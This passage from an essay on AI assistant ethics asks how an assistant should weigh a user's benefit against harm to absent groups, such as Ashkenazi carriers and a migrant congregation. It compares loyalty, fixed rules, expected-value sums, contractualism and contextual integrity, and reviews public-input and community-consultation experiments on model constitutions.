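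Angelina Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions for *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), some of which require a model to treat groups differently and some of which require it not to. They found that the ability to tell these apart is separate from the kinds of fairness that existing tests measure, and that methods for reducing bias could make it worse. A model that scores low for stereotyping may therefore still fail to give accurate advice about inherited risk, because it may have learned to avoid the subject.

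Most of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, so the exact rates of bias may no longer apply. The experiments still show that a model can give users worse answers because of their group, even though each answer looks normal. The person served worse is usually the user or a patient the user describes. These tests do not cover cases where a user gets an excellent answer that harms other people.

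### Harm to a group that nobody names

Case B combines features that existing tests examine separately. IDP-Bench covers absent people, but they are identifiable individuals whose information is already in the data. CIMemories tests whether information reaches the wrong reader, but the information is about the user. The bias audits concern groups but measure how a model treats their members one at a time. None of these tests checks whether an assistant notices that a helpful and accurate answer would expose a group whose members it cannot name. Developers may have run such tests privately.

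This is harder to test than the leak of a medical record. Testers have no list of victims to check the answer against, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. There is often no agreed correct answer, because congregations differ on whether they want to be found.

Researchers could still learn something by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. They could give an assistant the same location history and ask for a private plan in one version and a plan for an employer in another. They could vary whether the regular Friday appointment is at a gym or a place of worship, and whether the congregation publishes its timetable. An assistant that takes account of the group should leave out the appointment's address only when the plan is for someone else, the place is sensitive and its timetable is not public. Unlike IDP-Bench, this design would penalise an assistant that removed every place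 of worship from every calendar.

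## How should a group's interest be weighed against the user's?

Anyone running such an experiment would first have to decide how much the congregation's safety matters compared with what the user wants. Developers' published rules set no fixed weights. An assistant could handle the conflict in at least five ways. It could stay loyal to its user within the law, treat a group's claims as fixed limits, add up expected benefits and harms, follow principles that each affected person could accept, or keep information within the norms of the setting it came from.

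*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Gabriel and colleagues consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party to another's detriment, for example by helping a user in ways that harm society or by restricting a user too much for the sake of a collective goal. They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", and they warn that users' interests may take priority over everyone else's when the harm to others is thinly spread.

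The answer then depends on what counts as disproportionate. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling leave this to principles that emerge from fair public deliberation. They acknowledge that society contains many groups, but their scheme doesn't consider a small group separately from society as a whole. Most of society may not care about a congregation of migrants, or may even want immigration officers to find it. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk on this work stresses the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect, which would include the congregation, whatever the majority thinks of it.

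### Loyalty to the user

A fiduciary has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of doctors, whose patients lack their expertise and have to trust them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers owe users fiduciary duties because they design assistants to seem to act for the user, invite the user to rely on them, and keep control over the assistants' behavior. These duties apply to a general-purpose assistant once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal details.

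In case A, a loyal assistant would tell the user everything relevant about the BRCA founder variants. It would be just as helpful to an underwriter, as far as the law allowed. (American federal law stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but not life insurers.)

In case B, the assistant would put the congregation's address in the user's own plan. It might leave the address out of a copy for the user's employer, but only because the user might not want an employer to know their religion. Leaving it out for the congregation's sake would be harder to justify. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains, the legal duty of loyalty forbids agents to exploit gaps in their instructions for a third party's benefit without the consent of the person they serve. The assistant would have to ask the user first, and include the address if the user wanted it.

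The main problem with this position is that the law protects absent people poorly. The other 49 members probably have no legal claim over a sentence that names none of them, so an assistant could obey every law and still expose them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law considers third parties as well as the principal and the agent. But agency law mainly concerns third parties who deal with the agent, such as a seller who needs to know whether the agent can commit the buyer, and the other members of the congregation have no dealings with the assistant.

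Defenders of loyalty can reply that professionals' duties to their clients have always had limits. In an English case decided in 2020, a man with Huntington's disease had refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it, though each of his children had a 50% chance of inheriting it. The High Court ruled that the doctors had a duty to balance her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality, but found that they had not breached that duty. The daughter's position is close to that of the user's sister in case A. The ruling is less helpful to the congregation, because it concerned one identifiable person at high risk.

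Lange is concerned that developers will put their own interests before those of users, and he takes no position on conflicts between users and society. A developer could therefore accept all the duties he proposes and still set limits to protect outsiders, as long as it was open with users about those limits.

### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

Gabriel and colleagues question whether an assistant should weigh a user's benefit against someone else's privacy at all. People are often thought to have a right to privacy, which does not disappear just because someone would gain from violating it. If groups have such rights too, a developer could turn them into fixed limits on the assistant. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro says rule-based ethics is attractive for AI because it is popular, relatively tractable technically and committed to avoiding harm, but he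 doubts that following moral rules makes an AI system safe.

For case B, the rule might forbid an assistant from telling outsiders where a religious group meets unless the group has published the address. The assistant would then leave the address out of the employer's copy even if the user asked to include it, whereas a loyal assistant would include it. For case A, a rule might forbid using ethnicity to estimate an insurance applicant's risk of illness. The wording matters because a rule against inferring health risks from ethnicity for any purpose would deny the user a warning that could save their life.

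Rigid limits can have terrible results. If someone collapsed during the Friday service, a rule without exceptions would stop the assistant from sending the address to an ambulance crew. More generally, almost any answer has some tiny chance of exposing someone, so a limit that ruled out every such chance would let the assistant say very little. A limit that ruled out only serious risks would need a threshold, and someone would have to weigh benefits against harms to set it.

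Defenders can accept this and still prefer limits. A developer that weighs these considerations in advance has time to take advice and write in exceptions for emergencies. Users then know what to expect and cannot talk the assistant out of the rule. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also see a place for rules, which store the results of earlier negotiations so that an AI system can apply them with little computation. But they would have the system reason more slowly when better decisions would justify the effort, so their rules are shortcuts rather than absolute limits.

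### Adding up benefits and harms

Another approach is to choose whichever action has the best expected result. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, explains how to calculate this. Multiply each possible good or bad effect by the chance that the action will cause it, then subtract the bad from the good. An act with a one in two chance of saving 20 lives and a one in five chance of losing five has an expected value of

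(1/2 × 20) − (1/5 × 5) = 9 lives.

In case A, the user may gain years of life from a private answer that does the group almost no harm, so the assistant should give it. In case B, suppose that including the address in the user's own plan is worth 1 unit to the user, and that the plan has a one in ten million chance of leading to a raid that harms the congregation by 50,000 units. The expected harm is only 0.005 units, so the assistant should include the address. In the employer's copy, the address might be worth 0.01 units to the user, and the chance of a raid might be one in 100,000. The expected harm is then 0.5 units, so the assistant should leave the address out. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot, because the address does so little for the user in a document meant for someone else.

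Many cases are closer than this. Suppose two million users ask an assistant which districts of a city to avoid, and each gains 1 unit from the answer, perhaps in safety or peace of mind. Each of the 50,000 people who live in those districts loses 0.00001 units per answer, because local shops lose a little business and visitors become slightly more wary.

| | One answer | Two million answers |
|---|---|---|
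| **Total gain to users** | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| **Total loss to residents** | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |
| **Gain to each user who asks** | 1 | 1 |
| **Loss to each resident** | 0.00001 | 20 |

No resident would notice the effect of one answer, but Parfit argued in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it is a serious error to ignore effects because they are unnoticeable. He imagined a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in the desert and a thousand other people who each have a pint of water. If they all pour their water into a cart and the men share it equally, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If unnoticeable benefits did not count, nobody would have a reason to contribute, yet together the contributions relieve the men's thirst. Similarly, a thousand torturers could each make a thousand victims' pain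 imperceptibly worse and together cause agony.

Some people doubt that a harm nobody can notice is a harm at all. Parfit thought it could be, but conceded that the opposite view was plausible. But he thought no one could plausibly deny that a very small chance is a chance. If each component of a nuclear reactor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, many reactors with many components will cause one fairly soon. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same question about the many people slightly exposed after the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal.

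An answer could also harm the residents by creating a small chance of a large loss. Suppose they lose nothing until the number of answers reaches a threshold that makes the last supermarket close, and then they lose 20 units each. If each of the two million answers is equally likely to be the one that reaches the threshold, each has a one in two million chance of causing a total loss of a million units. The expected harm per answer is therefore 0.5 units, as before.

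Adding up the gains and losses favours answering by two to one. Someone who rounded the residents' losses down to zero would have reached the same verdict, but only by luck. If 150,000 people lived in the districts, they would lose 1.5 units in total from each answer, and adding up would favour withholding it, even though each resident's loss would still seem small enough to round to zero.

Critics of this method object that it allows large losses for a few people as long as enough others gain a little. Each resident loses 20 units so that each of two million users can gain 1, and the number of users does not make any resident's loss smaller. One reply is to still add up gains and losses but give some people's losses more weight. If the residents' losses count more than double, they outweigh the users' gains.

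McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, gives a reason why it should matter how concentrated a harm is. In one case, a thousand people each give a barely perceptible shock to the same thousand victims, who together suffer agony. In the other, each of the thousand people shocks a different thousand victims, so a million people feel a mild annoyance. The total pain is the same, but McMahan argues that it is worse to contribute to the agony, and that this would still be hard to deny if the annoyances added up to five times as much pain. The residents' million units of loss fall on only 50,000 people. If the same loss were spread over 50 million people, each would lose 0.02 units, and the case for withholding the answer would be much weaker.

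But a developer that gave the residents' losses a weight of 1.9 would have its model answer, and one that gave them a weight of 2.1 would not. The arithmetic can't determine which weight is right. Levine and colleagues suggest counting everyone equally as a reasonable default, but allow for other weights that suit a system's function. It matters a great deal who sets the weights, because an assistant built to serve its user might even give extra weight to the user's gains.

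### Principles that each person could accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To judge whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare that person's objection with the objection that any other single person would have to the alternatives. People cannot strengthen their objection by adding other people's to it.

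*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) notes that objections must also be "generic", meaning that they rest on reasons anyone in that position would have. An assistant that knows nothing about a particular congregation can therefore still consider what anyone at risk of deportation would object to.

In the districts example, each resident can object to losing 20 units, and no user can object to losing more than 1, so the residents win even though the users' gains add up to twice as much. In case A, the user could die without the warning about founder variants, and nobody has an equally strong objection to giving it. An insurance applicant with a Jewish surname has a strong objection to paying for a cancer risk they probably don't have, while each of the insurer's other customers would save very little. In case B, a member who could be deported has a much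 stronger objection to an employer getting the address than the user has to leaving it out.

Ignoring numbers can be hard to accept. If only one person lived in the districts, that person would still lose 20 units, and Scanlon's test seems to require the assistant to withhold an answer worth two million units in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which a lifeguard has time to save either five swimmers stranded on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same objection to being left to drown, so it may seem that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some contractualists reply that when objections are equally strong, the additional people should break the tie, because otherwise their presence would make no difference.

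That reply does not help the users, whose objections are weaker than the resident's. Contractualists could insist that many small conveniences never outweigh one person's serious loss. This is convincing if 20 units is the loss of a livelihood and 1 unit is a slightly more pleasant walk, but much less so if the resident's loss is only as bad as 20 slightly less pleasant walks.

A contractualist can object to the reason for a burden as well as its size. An assistant might steer people away from a district because of its robbery rate or because of its residents' race, and the harm to the residents could be the same. On Scanlon's view, the residents can reject a principle that allows steering by race because it fails to respect them. Someone who only adds up gains and losses cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

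Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens. Suppose that a million users forward a weekly plan to an employer, and that one of these plans leads to a deportation. If we judge by prospects, the risk to any one worshipper is tiny, so a small benefit to the user might outweigh it. If we judge by what happens, the deported person's objection is stronger than any user's. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should judge by what happens, because judging by prospects has implications they would find very hard to accept. But judging by what happens could rule out a great deal, since almost anything that millions of people do, including driving, eventually kills or ruins someone.

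Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could approximate an agreement by simulating what each affected person would say in a negotiation. Their version differs from Scanlon's because it looks for arrangements that benefit everyone. They propose measuring the benefit of an arrangement x by

Πᵢ Δuᵢ(x),

the product of each person's gain compared with having no agreement. A product rewards sharing. If two people gain 10 and 1, the sum is 11 and the product is 10, while if they gain 5 each, the sum is only 10 but the product is 25. The residents in the districts example lose 20 units each, so they would have no reason to agree unless they received something in return.

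The simulated residents would be the assistant's own invention, however, and it might get them wrong. In an actual negotiation, they could correct it.

### One model, millions of answers

Some of these verdicts depend on whether we judge a single answer or the policy of giving it to everyone who asks. People use a similar idea when they ask "What if everyone did that?" Levine and colleagues call this universalisation and include it among the methods an AI system could use. The usual criticism is that not everyone will do it, and Parfit warns that ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous. This criticism is much weaker when we judge the policy of a widely used model, because the model will give millions of people similar answers to the same question.

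In the districts example, Scanlon's test favors the user when applied to a single answer but the residents when applied to all the answers together. A single answer benefits a user by 1 unit and harms each resident by 0.00001 units, so the user's claim is 100,000 times as strong. Two million answers harm each resident by 20 units, so each resident's claim is 20 times as strong as any user's. An assistant that compared people one at a time in each conversation would answer every user and miss the total harm to each resident.

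For someone who adds up gains and losses, it makes no difference whether answers are judged one at a time or together as long as the losses mount evenly, because the ratio is two to one either way. It can make a difference when there is a threshold. Suppose the supermarket closes once 500,000 users have received the answer, and the developer is certain that two million will ask. Withholding any one answer would not keep the supermarket open, so each answer appears harmless when judged alone, even though the residents lose a million units from all the answers together.

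Parfit argued in 1984 that we should sometimes appeal to what a group of people do together. By 1988 he had changed his mind, partly because individuals, not groups, make decisions. That dispute hardly matters for an assistant, because the developer makes one decision about how the model will respond to everyone. If the developer trains it to recommend avoiding certain districts, that single act leads to two million answers.

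It is less clear how broadly to describe the policy. Suppose the same two million users each ask about 30 different cities over several years, and each city has 50,000 residents in the districts they avoid. If the developer considers one city at a time, each resident loses 20 units and each user gains 1. If it considers a general policy of answering such questions, each resident still loses 20 but each user gains 30, so each user now has a stronger claim than each resident. Total gains are twice total losses in both cases.

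The broader description seems fairer in this case, because the developer would be choosing a general rule and the residents of each city could also use the assistant when they travelled. But a developer could make almost any harm look acceptable by including it in a broad enough policy of being helpful. The developer should also consider narrower rules that keep most of the benefit, such as giving travellers robbery figures without telling them to avoid whole districts.

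### The norms of the original setting

Contextual integrity, which OpenAI's rules already mention, is a way to judge whether a flow of information is proper without having to put a number on harm. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2010) describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of these can make the flow improper. For example, patients tell doctors about their health in confidence, so a doctor may consult a specialist but may not inform the patient's employer.

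In case A, the user's DNA may go to an adviser for medical purposes, but an underwriter would need a separate justification for using it. In case B, the address may go in the user's private plan but not to an employer, because the members shared it so they could worship together. Adding up gains and losses, applying Scanlon's test, or giving the assistant a suitable fixed limit would also keep the address out of the employer's copy. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about leaving it out without first deciding which theory is correct.

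Norms can be unjust or out of date, and there may be none for new technology. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default but allows a new flow of information if it better serves people's interests, wider moral values and the purposes of the setting. This makes contextual integrity less conservative, but it also requires the weighing that the theory seemed to avoid.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum acknowledged that raw data such as GPS coordinates can escape these norms because they appear to have no meaning, so nobody has a settled expectation about who may receive them. Once the assistant infers that the coordinates mark a place of worship, it can apply the norms for information about worship. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what an assistant should pass on than what it should collect. It offers little help with the districts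 example, where the assistant might use only published crime statistics and send no private information anywhere it shouldn't.

### What the simple figures leave out

The weighing also depends on how many users could get the same answer elsewhere. If 90% of the two million users would find equally good advice about the districts from another source, with the same effect on residents, the assistant is responsible for only a tenth of the gains and a tenth of the losses. The total gains are still twice the total losses, so adding up still favours answering. On Scanlon's test, each resident now loses only 2 units because of this assistant, while a user who could not have found the advice elsewhere still gains 1. The resident still has the stronger claim, but if more than 95% of users could find the advice elsewhere, each resident would lose less than 1 unit and the user's claim would be stronger.

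This reasoning is dangerous if every developer relies on it, since each could truthfully say that the residents would suffer anyway. Parfit discusses a case with the same structure, in which two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Availability elsewhere is a better excuse when the harm would occur even if every developer held back. For example, the figure of 1 in 40 for Ashkenazi Jews has long been in the medical literature, so withholding it from the user in case A would protect nobody.

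Estimates of harm are also very uncertain. Adding up favours answering only if the cost to each resident is less than

1 / 50,000 = 0.00002 units

per answer, which is just twice the assumed figure. Nobody can measure such small effects. If the true cost could be anywhere from a tenth of the assumed figure to ten times as much, the residents' total loss could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million units. Treating an uncertain loss as zero would repeat the mistake of ignoring small effects, but treating the worst case as certain would rule out many useful answers.

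A cautious compromise can be right even when another option is certain to turn out better. In another of Parfit's examples, ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing one of two gates would save all ten if the rescuers guessed correctly and none if they didn't, while closing a third gate would save nine either way. The rescuers should close the third gate. Similarly, an assistant unsure about the harm to residents might name a few streets where robberies are common at night instead of calling whole districts unsafe. That answer might turn out slightly more or less cautious than it should be, but it would avoid the worst mistakes in either direction.

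Some users also belong to the group that the answers harm. A resident who asks which districts to avoid gains 1 unit, and the answer harms that resident by only 0.00001 units, so asking makes sense. But if everyone receives an answer, the answers together harm the resident by 20 units, leaving the resident 19 units worse off. *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* describes the same problem among commuters. Each gets to work faster by car than by bus, but when most of them drive, the traffic delays everyone. A resident's question is therefore not evidence that residents accept the policy of answering it. Similarly, every member of the congregation might want a detailed weekly plan and still want the others not to share the address.

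### Paternalism and withheld facts

An assistant that tries to protect groups may end up making decisions for them. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. If an assistant refuses to tell a tourist which streets are dangerous because the answer might hurt residents, it restricts the tourist for other people's benefit, which Gabriel and colleagues would count as misalignment if done excessively. The assistant is paternalistic towards the residents if it decides, without asking them, that they are better off when nobody discusses crime in their area. Many of them may want the figures published so that they can demand better street lighting. In case A, leaving out the founder variants to spare Ashkenazi Jews stigma would mean failing to warn one of them about cancer.

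Withholding facts can also make prejudice worse. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr studied laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black applicants, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Some employers who could no longer see who had a record probably guessed from race instead.

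Users who cannot get crime figures might avoid any neighbourhood where the residents look poor or foreign. Some of the people harmed would live in safe districts and would have benefited from accurate figures. An assistant that withholds an answer should therefore consider the harm done by whatever users will rely on instead. Withholding may still be right, because crime figures can be misleading. For example, police record more offences in places they patrol more heavily.

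The paternalism objection is much weaker when the assistant keeps nothing from the user, as when it leaves the congregation's address out of the employer's copy. If the assistant mentions the omission, the user can explain that the congregation advertises its services and ask for the address to be put back. Otherwise, neither the user nor the congregation can correct the assistant if it has guessed wrong about what the members want.

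## Who should speak for an absent group?

An assistant that leaves the congregation's address out of the employer's copy is guessing what 49 strangers want. Every approach except simple loyalty to the user requires someone to say what the group's interest is and how much it counts. That could be the developer, the general public through an open process, the affected community, or the model itself, by simulating what members would say.

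Three tests help to compare candidates to speak for an absent group: whether its members have authorised the candidate, whether what the candidate says about them is accurate, and whether they can correct the candidate. A candidate can pass one test and fail another, since an elected leader may misreport what members think and an outsider they never authorised may describe it accurately.

| | Do members authorise it? | Is it accurate? | Can members correct it? |
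|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | No | On dangers it already knows about | If they can safely complain |
| **Public process** | Only as part of the whole public | Poor on small groups' concerns | Only if the organisers ask again |
| **Affected community** | Yes, if it is organised | Usually the best available | Yes, if it keeps a say once the rules exist |
| **Simulation** | No | Better on typical members than on unusual ones | Not during the conversation |

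### The developer

AI developers now do most of the work of speaking for absent groups. Amanda Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution, and she and her colleagues also credit many other people inside and outside Anthropic, as well as several Claude models. No absent group chose any of them. *Desired behaviors*, a critique of how machine learning researchers handle ethics, finds a similar gap in the field's best-known list of values, "helpful, honest, and harmless". Anthropic researchers justified this list in 2021 partly by saying that it seemed to capture most of what "we want from an aligned AI". *Desired behaviors* calls this justification circular, and the justification also doesn't specify who "we" are.

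A developer can make up for some of this by publishing its rules. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that publication lets people see which behaviour a company intends, give feedback and hold it to account. (Carlsmith co-wrote Claude's constitution but was speaking only for himself.) Absent people can then try to correct the developer, but only if they know they are affected and can safely complain, which rules out the congregation and many carriers of a founder variant.

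Developers can also seek advice. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These were mainly about how good character forms, and Anthropic hopes they "might inform" the constitution, so they amount to consultation rather than consent. Still, clergy are likely to know which congregations are afraid of being found, and a developer could ask them without any congregation having to identify itself.

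Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for what AI companies are building. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic has tried letting the public choose a model's rules.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI, to have ordinary Americans write a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not make the sample representative by race because they depended on the survey company's demographic tools. They also screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants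 in unfiltered pilots had submitted off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person. The organisers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

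Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus",

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s),

which multiplies together the estimated chances that a random member of each opinion group g agrees. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is only 0.38, so a majority cannot easily impose a rule on a large minority. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

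About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The full texts in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* also differ in how they protect absent people. The company's version favoured answers with the least private information "belonging to others" and with fewer harmful generalisations "about groups of people". The public's version favoured the response that "least invades privacy", without specifying whose, and opposed racism, sexism and discrimination, though it also included a broad principle against harming "the user or anyone else".

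Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. During training, a model judged which of two answers better fit a principle, and those judgements guided the training. The two models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who compared them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) calls this difference clear but small. The same model was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model did not take a position.

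These results show that public input can change a model, but not that the model followed the public's principles, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The experiment also used the same training prompts for both models. Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

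### How a small group disappears in a vote

Huang and colleagues consider the process potentially fair because every participant could speak and vote on equal terms. But equal votes do not account for some participants having more at stake than others. A rule about revealing places of worship might slightly inconvenience most voters and lead to the deportation of a few others, yet every voter would have one vote.

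A small group may also be missing from the sample. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so a random sample of 1,002 has about a two in three chance of including nobody from a group of 100,000. A group that makes up 1% of adults would have about ten participants on average. Suppose the sample splits into opinion groups of 600 and 400, all ten are in the larger one, and everyone votes on a rule allowing assistants to pass on any address a user has shared. If only those ten object, support in the larger group is 98.3%, and the rule scores 0.983.

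A rule to protect them could fail without a single vote against it. Suppose the ten support a ban on revealing where vulnerable religious groups meet, and so do 80% of everyone else, while the remaining 20% choose "pass / unsure" because they have never thought about it. The score is then

0.803 × 0.80 ≈ 0.64,

which is below the cut-off. A statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each to be included. The score therefore protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own opinion group, but not a few people scattered through the others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of majority rule.

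In the real vote, the researchers also dropped the two most relevant statements because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One said that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. One of the organisers' own examples said that AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", but none of the 75 principles gives them priority. Selecting for consensus thus removed the question of how much a group's interest should count against an individual's. Huang and colleagues also did not say how the model should resolve conflicts between the remaining principles.

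A vote can work better than this. People can vote to protect strangers, and participants might have supported the congregation if its members could have explained the danger first. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce more considered views.

### Public input since 2023

The experiment did not give the public control over Claude's values, and Anthropic staff still lead the writing of the constitution. Two years later, OpenAI tested a different method. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model that ranked the same answers using OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political and sexual content.

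OpenAI changed some of the Model Spec as a result, but it focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, so a small group's concern could be left out here too. It also didn't check its final proposals with the participants. The participants judged individual answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did not necessarily consider wider social effects. Someone judging a single weekly plan would see that it is useful to one user but wouldn't see what happens when a million users forward theirs.

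*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes public input as a way to give a model's constitution legitimacy beyond the judgement of a small engineering team. That seems right for general rules that affect everyone in similar ways, but it does not qualify the public to speak for each group within it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would matter to the congregation, which fears a government, but an assembly would still need to hear from groups too small to win seats in it.

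### Asking the people affected

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked members of marginalised groups directly. They held eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people: 12 women, nine Latino or Latina participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech against each group first listed common themes. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on these themes, and picked ones in which it was unclear whether the chatbot had behaved badly.

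Participants rated each conversation, discussed it for part of a 90-minute session and rated it again. In one example, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry meant they were no longer underprivileged enough for a scholarship. One participant wanted the chatbot to admit it couldn't tell and refer the user to someone who could. The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, which outside experts compared with what participants had said.

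Ten of these rules called for impartiality, while none of the principles Anthropic was then using for Claude did. Participants also wanted sources, context and less certainty. All four communities wanted chatbots to avoid harmful generalisations about groups and assumptions about the user. African American participants objected to inferring race from skin colour. Some comments concerned differences within a group. In a discussion of the pay gap, for instance, women pointed out that an answer about motherhood ignored women without children.

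None of the 38 rules fell into the category of respect for human rights, which included privacy and was covered by both Anthropic's and Meta's rules. This is only weak evidence that participants didn't care about privacy, because the researchers had chosen conversations about harmful speech. Even a community-centred process depends on who chooses the examples, and showing participants a weekly plan containing a congregation's address might have led to very different rules.

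STELA does well on accuracy, at least on the subjects participants discussed, but less well on the other tests. Nobody had elected the 44 participants, and 12 people cannot authorise anything for all Southeast Asian Americans. The researchers wrote the rules and had experts, not the participants, check them. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. They also say it is not yet known whether models that follow such rules do less harm.

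*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) builds on STELA and similar work by also involving communities in testing models, in this case health chatbots. Community members help collect the test data, and their views and those of experts together determine what counts as a good answer. This allows more correction than a list of rules, because people can object when a model follows a sensible rule in a harmful way. In a similar test for case A, Ashkenazi patients could judge whether an answer about BRCA variants was useful to a user and how an insurer might use it.

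Communities could also have their own models. CIP, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 experiment, hoped that communities would use the technique to train models suited to their needs, and Anthropic (2023) also promoted it for that purpose. But a model trained by the congregation would protect it only when people used that model, and the danger in case B comes from a general assistant that has no information about the congregation.

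An organised community can authorise a spokesperson and replace a bad one, so it can pass all three tests. Juengst's objection still applies to the carriers, who have no leaders and no complete list of members. STELA is a useful precedent for hidden groups. Its participants identified themselves by two letters and remained anonymous to the researchers, although they appeared on video. Members of several migrant congregations could also describe their fears anonymously, preferably without video, and a developer could write a general rule without learning where any congregation meets.

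### Simulated members

An assistant could also simulate what the group's members would say, as Levine and colleagues propose. This takes seconds and reveals nothing about the user, but its accuracy depends on how well a model can portray absent people.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models in a study with 3,200 participants. It covered 16 identities, such as Black women, people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z. The researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, all in their own words, then asked the models to answer as a member.

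The models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' own answers. When the models were asked what life in America is like for someone with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons across models and measures. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

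Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors' backgrounds. When a text names a group, an outsider may well have written it. The problem should be worst for people who don't know they belong to a group, such as untested carriers, because they cannot have written anything as members.

The models also made groups look too uniform, giving answers that varied less than those of real members on nearly every measure. When asked a question 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five broad categories of answer. Their non-binary characters tended to complain that people ignored their pronouns, whereas real non-binary participants described more varied experiences. When the researchers made GPT-4's word choices more random, it began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

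This flattening would be dangerous for the congregation in which 45 members want visitors and five could be deported. A faithful simulation of ten randomly chosen members would include at least one of the five about 69% of the time. A model that always gave the most typical answer would never include them, no matter how many members it simulated.

The experiments date from mid-2023, and today's models are far more capable. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, but make no claim about models trained in substantially different ways. Earlier studies found that models could reproduce the average results of some experiments on people. Even an accurate average would help little here, because the group members most at risk are unusual.

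### When a rough simulation is better than silence

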